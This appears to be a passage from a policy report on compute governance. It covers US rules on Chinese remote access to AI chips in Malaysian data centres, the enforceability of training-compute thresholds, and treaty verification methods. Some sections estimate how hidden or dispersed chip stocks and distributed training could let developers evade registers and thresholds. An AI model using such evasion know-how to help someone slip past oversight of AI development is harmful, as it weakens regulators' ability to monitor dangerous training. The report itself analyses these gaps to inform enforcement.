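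Nvidia has reportedly limited Chinese customers to 49 per cent. If this means 49 per cent of a data centre's compute, it would keep the centre just outside BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but it would not keep a large centre under the new threshold, as the third row shows.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's authority to regulate rental without a new law is also doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods. The Remote Access Security Act would extend that power to remote use of those goods through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce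 it again.

WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A data centre operator that challenged the rule in court would surely raise this.

BIS has drafted most of the rule to stay within existing law. Formally, BIS licenses the shipment of chips to a data centre and considers the tenants only to decide whether a licence is necessary. A change of tenant counts as a change in the chip's end use, and BIS has long regulated such changes. The requirement that existing providers obtain a licence within 90 days is harder to defend, because their chips have already arrived and the use isn't changing. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Data centres may apply anyway to avoid future export restrictions, since BIS clearly has the power to refuse them new chips.

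The rule's origins have raised further doubts. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted, though this doesn't make the rule unlawful.

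### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the American rules, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would ask Washington to explain the licences and the rules on serving third parties, and then notify all 117 approved data-centre projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips.

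His ministry doesn't yet know how much Chinese business is at stake, because operators haven't given it details about their customers in China. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the controlled chips they import, and the government expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The American deadline is in February 2027. Operators will probably have to work out for themselves which tenants count as Chinese, and the confidentiality agreements that Tan described limit what they can tell anyone else.

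Investors reacted at once, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to the data-centre boom, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A forecast by the bank CIMB suggests a much smaller effect on the whole economy. In its worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, but much of that money goes on imported machines, which add little to national output.

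Amir also argued that Western companies dominate Malaysia's largest data centres and use them mainly for their own needs. This is hard to reconcile with S&P's estimate that Chinese companies lease about 65 per cent of Johor's capacity, unless he meant only the sites that the big cloud companies own.

### What Chinese tenants can do

A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor can ask its provider to apply for a licence, or restrict the chips to recommending products and videos. It can spread its work over unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at each. It can also move to a data centre that uses Chinese chips, though it may struggle to find one because Huawei's chips are scarce even in China.

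Chinese developers could also rent chips in the United States. National Law Review points out that the new rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they have never left the country. A Chinese developer that loses 5,000 H100s in Malaysia could in principle rent the same number in Virginia without a licence under this rule. American providers may refuse for other reasons, and a Chinese company may not want its models on servers that US investigators can search. Still, a government that wants to deny compute to Chinese developers has little reason to exempt the data centres it can regulate most easily.

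### Renting compared with selling

The exemption makes more sense to people who would rather Chinese companies rent chips than own them. A provider can cut a customer off, keeps records of who used what, and earns money that would otherwise go to smugglers or Chinese chipmakers.

Cutting off a rental customer is much more effective when the customer needs the chips every day to serve millions of users than when it has just finished training a model. Suppose a Chinese company gets 10,000 H100s and the United States withdraws permission after 90 days. If the company rented the chips, it loses them then, whereas if it bought them, it could use them for perhaps four years, about 16 times as long. But at 40 per cent of full speed, 90 days of use provides about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. By then the company may have trained its model and copied it to China, where no provider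 can delete it.

A ban on rental also has to allow for what tenants would use instead. Let s be the share of their rented compute that they would replace with smuggled chips or others that the United States can't switch off. Let c be the share of lawful rental that the United States could cut off in time during a crisis. With a ban, the tenants enter the crisis with s of their former compute. Without one, they are left with 1 − c. Lawful rental leaves them with less only if:

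c > 1 − s

If tenants barred from renting would replace 30 per cent of that compute from other sources, allowing rental would leave them with less compute in a crisis only if the United States could cut off more than 70 per cent of rentals in time. If they would replace 60 per cent, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. This comparison covers only the crisis itself, and lawful rental would also have given the tenants more compute in the years before it.

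The value of c is likely to be high in Virginia, where a court order binds the provider, and much lower at a foreign data centre that depends on Chinese tenants and may not have told anyone about them. BIS could raise it through licences that require the provider to send monthly usage records, accept audits and agree to end the service within a day of an order. It could also approve short rentals more readily than long ones, or favour tenants who run finished models over those who train new ones, although a provider would struggle to confirm which a tenant was doing.

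## Can limits on training compute be enforced when capacity is pooled out of sight?

A training threshold depends on the number of operations used to train a model, and usually only the developer knows that number. If the developer used smuggled chips, or rented chips under another company's name, a regulator would have to find that capacity before it could show that the reported figure was too low.

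### Who counts the operations

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice, because it gives a small office a clear way to decide which models to examine.

California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), these developers must meet transparency rules, report incidents and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or face penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

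A developer can count the operations in two ways. The first starts from the model's design. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text, so the total is:

6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU threshold but well under California's. Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their full speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. An H100 at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the same model would need roughly 26 million H100-hours.

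Governments still rely on developers' own reports because only the developer has all the inputs for either calculation, such as how much text the model was trained on, which runs were failed experiments, and how much further training followed the main run. The penalty for a false report is small compared with the cost of training. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so California's maximum penalty would add less than 1 per cent. A large company probably worries more about an employee exposing the false report than about the penalty.

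### What other records could confirm

A cloud provider's bills can be used to calculate the most computation a developer could have done on that provider's chips. If the bills show 10 million H100-hours in a year, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even at full speed on 16-bit numbers, so the developer cannot have carried out a 10^26 FLOP training run on them alone. But the bills can't show that the developer crossed the EU threshold, because the same hours could have gone into training several smaller models or answering users' questions.

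Patterns of power use and network traffic help to separate these activities. Ansari reports that software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If it misclassified one job in 20, a provider with 10,000 large jobs would have 500 errors to sort out. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a developer divides a run among several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that divided runs would be hard to detect unless providers share information. The US rental threshold of 12 million TPP applies to each data centre separately, so it doesn't produce the combined totals a regulator would need.

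A chipmaker's sales records show how much capacity each buyer could have had, but not how the buyer used it. The H100 contains counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them a weak safeguard against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the chip's low-level software can access them. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, regulators could not rely on it until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

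### What a hidden stock could train

Suppose all 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute worked on one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. They would perform:

660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

The whole stock of about 660,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 200 times the EU threshold and 20 times California's. One per cent of the stock, or 6,600 chips, would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The chips presumably have many owners, who would have to stop their own work and cooperate, so the figure for the whole stock is an upper limit, not a forecast.

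If a training run goes unreported under a disclosure law, one developer escapes its duties. An international ban on large training runs is more fragile, because each country gives something up on the understanding that its rivals will too. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that specify a ban. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the estimated smuggled stock |
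|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Strictest proposed treaty | 320 | 0.05% |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; one proposed treaty | 3,200 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | 32,000 | 5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Two proposed treaties | 320,000 | 49% |

Running the chips for a year instead of 90 days would cut each of these numbers to about a quarter. Enforcing a treaty that lasts for years therefore requires finding smaller stocks than those in the table.

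The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would address hidden pooling by requiring countries to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. To exceed the limit sooner with unregistered hardware, a developer would have to make many separate clusters work as one.

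### Why dispersed chips are worth less

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes some data, calculates how the model should change, and exchanges its results with every other group before continuing. Inside a data centre, this takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

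Researchers have reduced the problem by letting the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, and the sites then combine their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality, and compressing the messages cuts it further.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase divides it by 1.5 again, using n sites divides it by about n^0.195, or 6 for 10,000 sites. Epoch AI calls that last figure a naive extrapolation, since nobody has trained a large model on so many sites.

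By this estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents spread across 10,000 sites would perform 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but the resulting model would be only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Because legal thresholds are based on the number of operations performed, a developer with scattered chips would cross them with a weaker model than a developer using a single data centre.

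By December 2025, the largest training runs distributed over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs in data centres. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest data-centre runs. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will get enough chips to do so this decade. These projects mostly came from small companies that pool other people's spare chips, so their results tell us little about what a government with its own hidden stock of chips could do.

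A developer loses much less by splitting training across a few medium-sized sites than across thousands of tiny ones. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can already get. Training went more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over the same distance. The underlying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), found that models trained with the new method performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. However, its experiments used only thousands of real chips and simulated larger numbers. Google also controlled every site and did not need to conceal the training.

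Companies have lawful reasons to keep improving these methods. One is to reduce the disruption from chip failures. In the paper's simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training made productive use of the chips only 40 per cent of the time, even when it could continue without the failed ones. Dividing the chips into 16 loosely connected groups raised this to 86 per cent. Another reason is power, since few places can supply several gigawatts at once. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Distributed training is therefore likely to improve even if nobody develops it to evade regulators.

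Rahman concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could already exceed existing thresholds using sites too small for any proposed register. One remedy is to register clusters by memory as well as speed, because large models need a lot of memory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that governments could lower the size at which clusters must be registered, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. A lower size threshold would bring many more harmless owners under supervision, and a capable adversary could probably disguise its traffic.

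### How inspectors could check declared chips

Countries that agreed to a limit would first declare their chips, and inspectors would then need to verify that nobody was using them for a banned training run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 catalogue of methods, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose "compute accounting". A data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of that work on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation.

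To rule out secret training runs, operators would have to account for their computing capacity very accurately. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40 per cent of full speed. Its operator would have to account for more than 99.2 per cent of that capacity to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 99.92 per cent to rule out one of 10^24. Repairs and idle time could easily leave a larger share unaccounted for.

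Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to exchange training updates with other groups. Inspectors could check this without seeing anyone's code. Methods like DiLoCo weaken the safeguard, though, because they let groups train a model together over much slower links.

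Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks for activities that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do;
- devices that copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, to check that the declared work adds up to the total;
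- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff; and
- national intelligence.

Each layer is meant to be able to expose a violation by itself, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others. Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon. The three hardware layers could probably be circumvented until engineers solve several hard problems, including how to prove that nobody has tampered with a chip's design.

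Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about acting early, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Barnett suggests that countries that trusted none of the monitoring could switch their chips off and let their rivals' inspectors confirm it, though they would lose everything useful the chips were doing.

### How much undeclared compute each method could miss

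Sensors can monitor only the chips that inspectors have found. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors could compare each country's declaration with production and sales records. *An International Agreement* points out that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through channels that left a trace. It suggests that inspectors check samples of sales records rather than all of them, and that countries share electricity data, which is less sensitive than most intelligence.

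Small gaps in these records would matter. If the declarations omitted 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and each missing chip was about as fast as an H100, the missing chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a million untraced chips is roughly five times the number missing in this example.

| Method | Undeclared stock it could miss | What that stock could do in 90 days |
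|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | About 1 million chips | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Satellite images and power data, if nobody hides the site | A site with fewer than about 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Satellite images and power data, if somebody hides the site | A site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Inspections of declared sites | Everything at undeclared sites | Depends on the other methods |
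| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Unknown, but small teams are the hardest to find | Unknown |

The methods have different weaknesses, so together they would miss less than any one alone. A secret site with 100,000 chips would have to go undetected by suppliers, satellites and electricity companies, and every employee would have to keep quiet. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out such a site but think it would be difficult to conceal. A site with 1,000 chips needs few staff and looks much like any other building with air conditioning. On these figures, a ban at 10^27 FLOP looks enforceable against all but the most determined governments, while enforcing a ban at 10^24 or 10^25 would depend largely on informants and luck.

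Tracking new chips is easier because few factories make them. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. But Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand and may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. A country that refused could not prove it had nothing to hide there, even if that were true.

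### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

As training methods improve, a developer needs to hide fewer chips to reach the same level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, reaching it would require 3,200 H100s for 90 days.

| Yearly improvement | H100s needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
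|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1,070 | 360 | 120 |
| 10 times | 320 | 32 | 3 |
| 60 times | 54 | 1 | Less than 1 |

At the slowest rate, training would still require a server room after three years, and a government could look for one. At the fastest rate, a single chip would be enough after two years, and no register could help. Nobody knows whether the fastest rate could last that long, but the range is so wide that it is risky to promise that any threshold will work for a decade.

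Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The compute that leading developers use has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold gradually covers a growing number of ordinary companies. A law that requires safety reports only from leading developers should therefore raise its threshold as their compute use grows. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability has to lower its threshold, because better algorithms make it possible to reach that level with less compute.

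### Post-training and inference

Developers pretrain a model on a huge amount of text and then improve it through post-training. Since late 2024 they have used post-training to teach models to reason through problems at length. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that many compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, although these were plainly among the best available. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, which it reported training with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

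Lawmakers can partly address this by counting post-training compute too. California's definition already includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. Caputo thinks the EU's phrase "cumulative compute" might have to be read quite broadly to cover the sources of a reasoning model's ability. But DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much compute on post-training as on the original training run before the total reached 10^25 operations.

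A training threshold that counts post-training still leaves out inference, the work of running a finished model, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may require large clusters that a treaty would already monitor. If they need only a few chips, inspectors would have to monitor far smaller sites than a training limit requires.

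### Changing what the rules measure

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would keep a compute threshold but have an expert panel revise it often. If a new model matched an older one's performance with a tenth of the training compute, the panel would know how far to lower the threshold. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without passing a new law. This works for models that somebody submits for testing, but if a secret project discovered a more efficient method, the panel would keep using an outdated threshold.

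Ball would regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules cover everything a leading developer builds, including systems it uses only internally. California has gone partway by placing heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This approach avoids arguments about how to count a model's training, and a company with millions of customers can't easily hide. But it offers little protection against a military laboratory or a front company that has chips but no published revenue.

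Barnett would go further and restrict research into more efficient training, at least under a treaty meant to last more than a few months. Relatively few people can make major advances, so governments could interview them regularly and might notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But governments would have to define the banned research without blocking useful work, and trust that no country was doing the banned research in classified laboratories. If AI systems learned to do the research, interviewing scientists would achieve much less.

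Inspectors would have to act before a banned training run finished, because the trained model would be easy to copy and run. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte of storage. Barnett doubts any country could prove it had deleted every copy. The run in the earlier examples takes 90 days, but the Commerce Department's inspection came more than two years after the alleged Supermicro scheme began.
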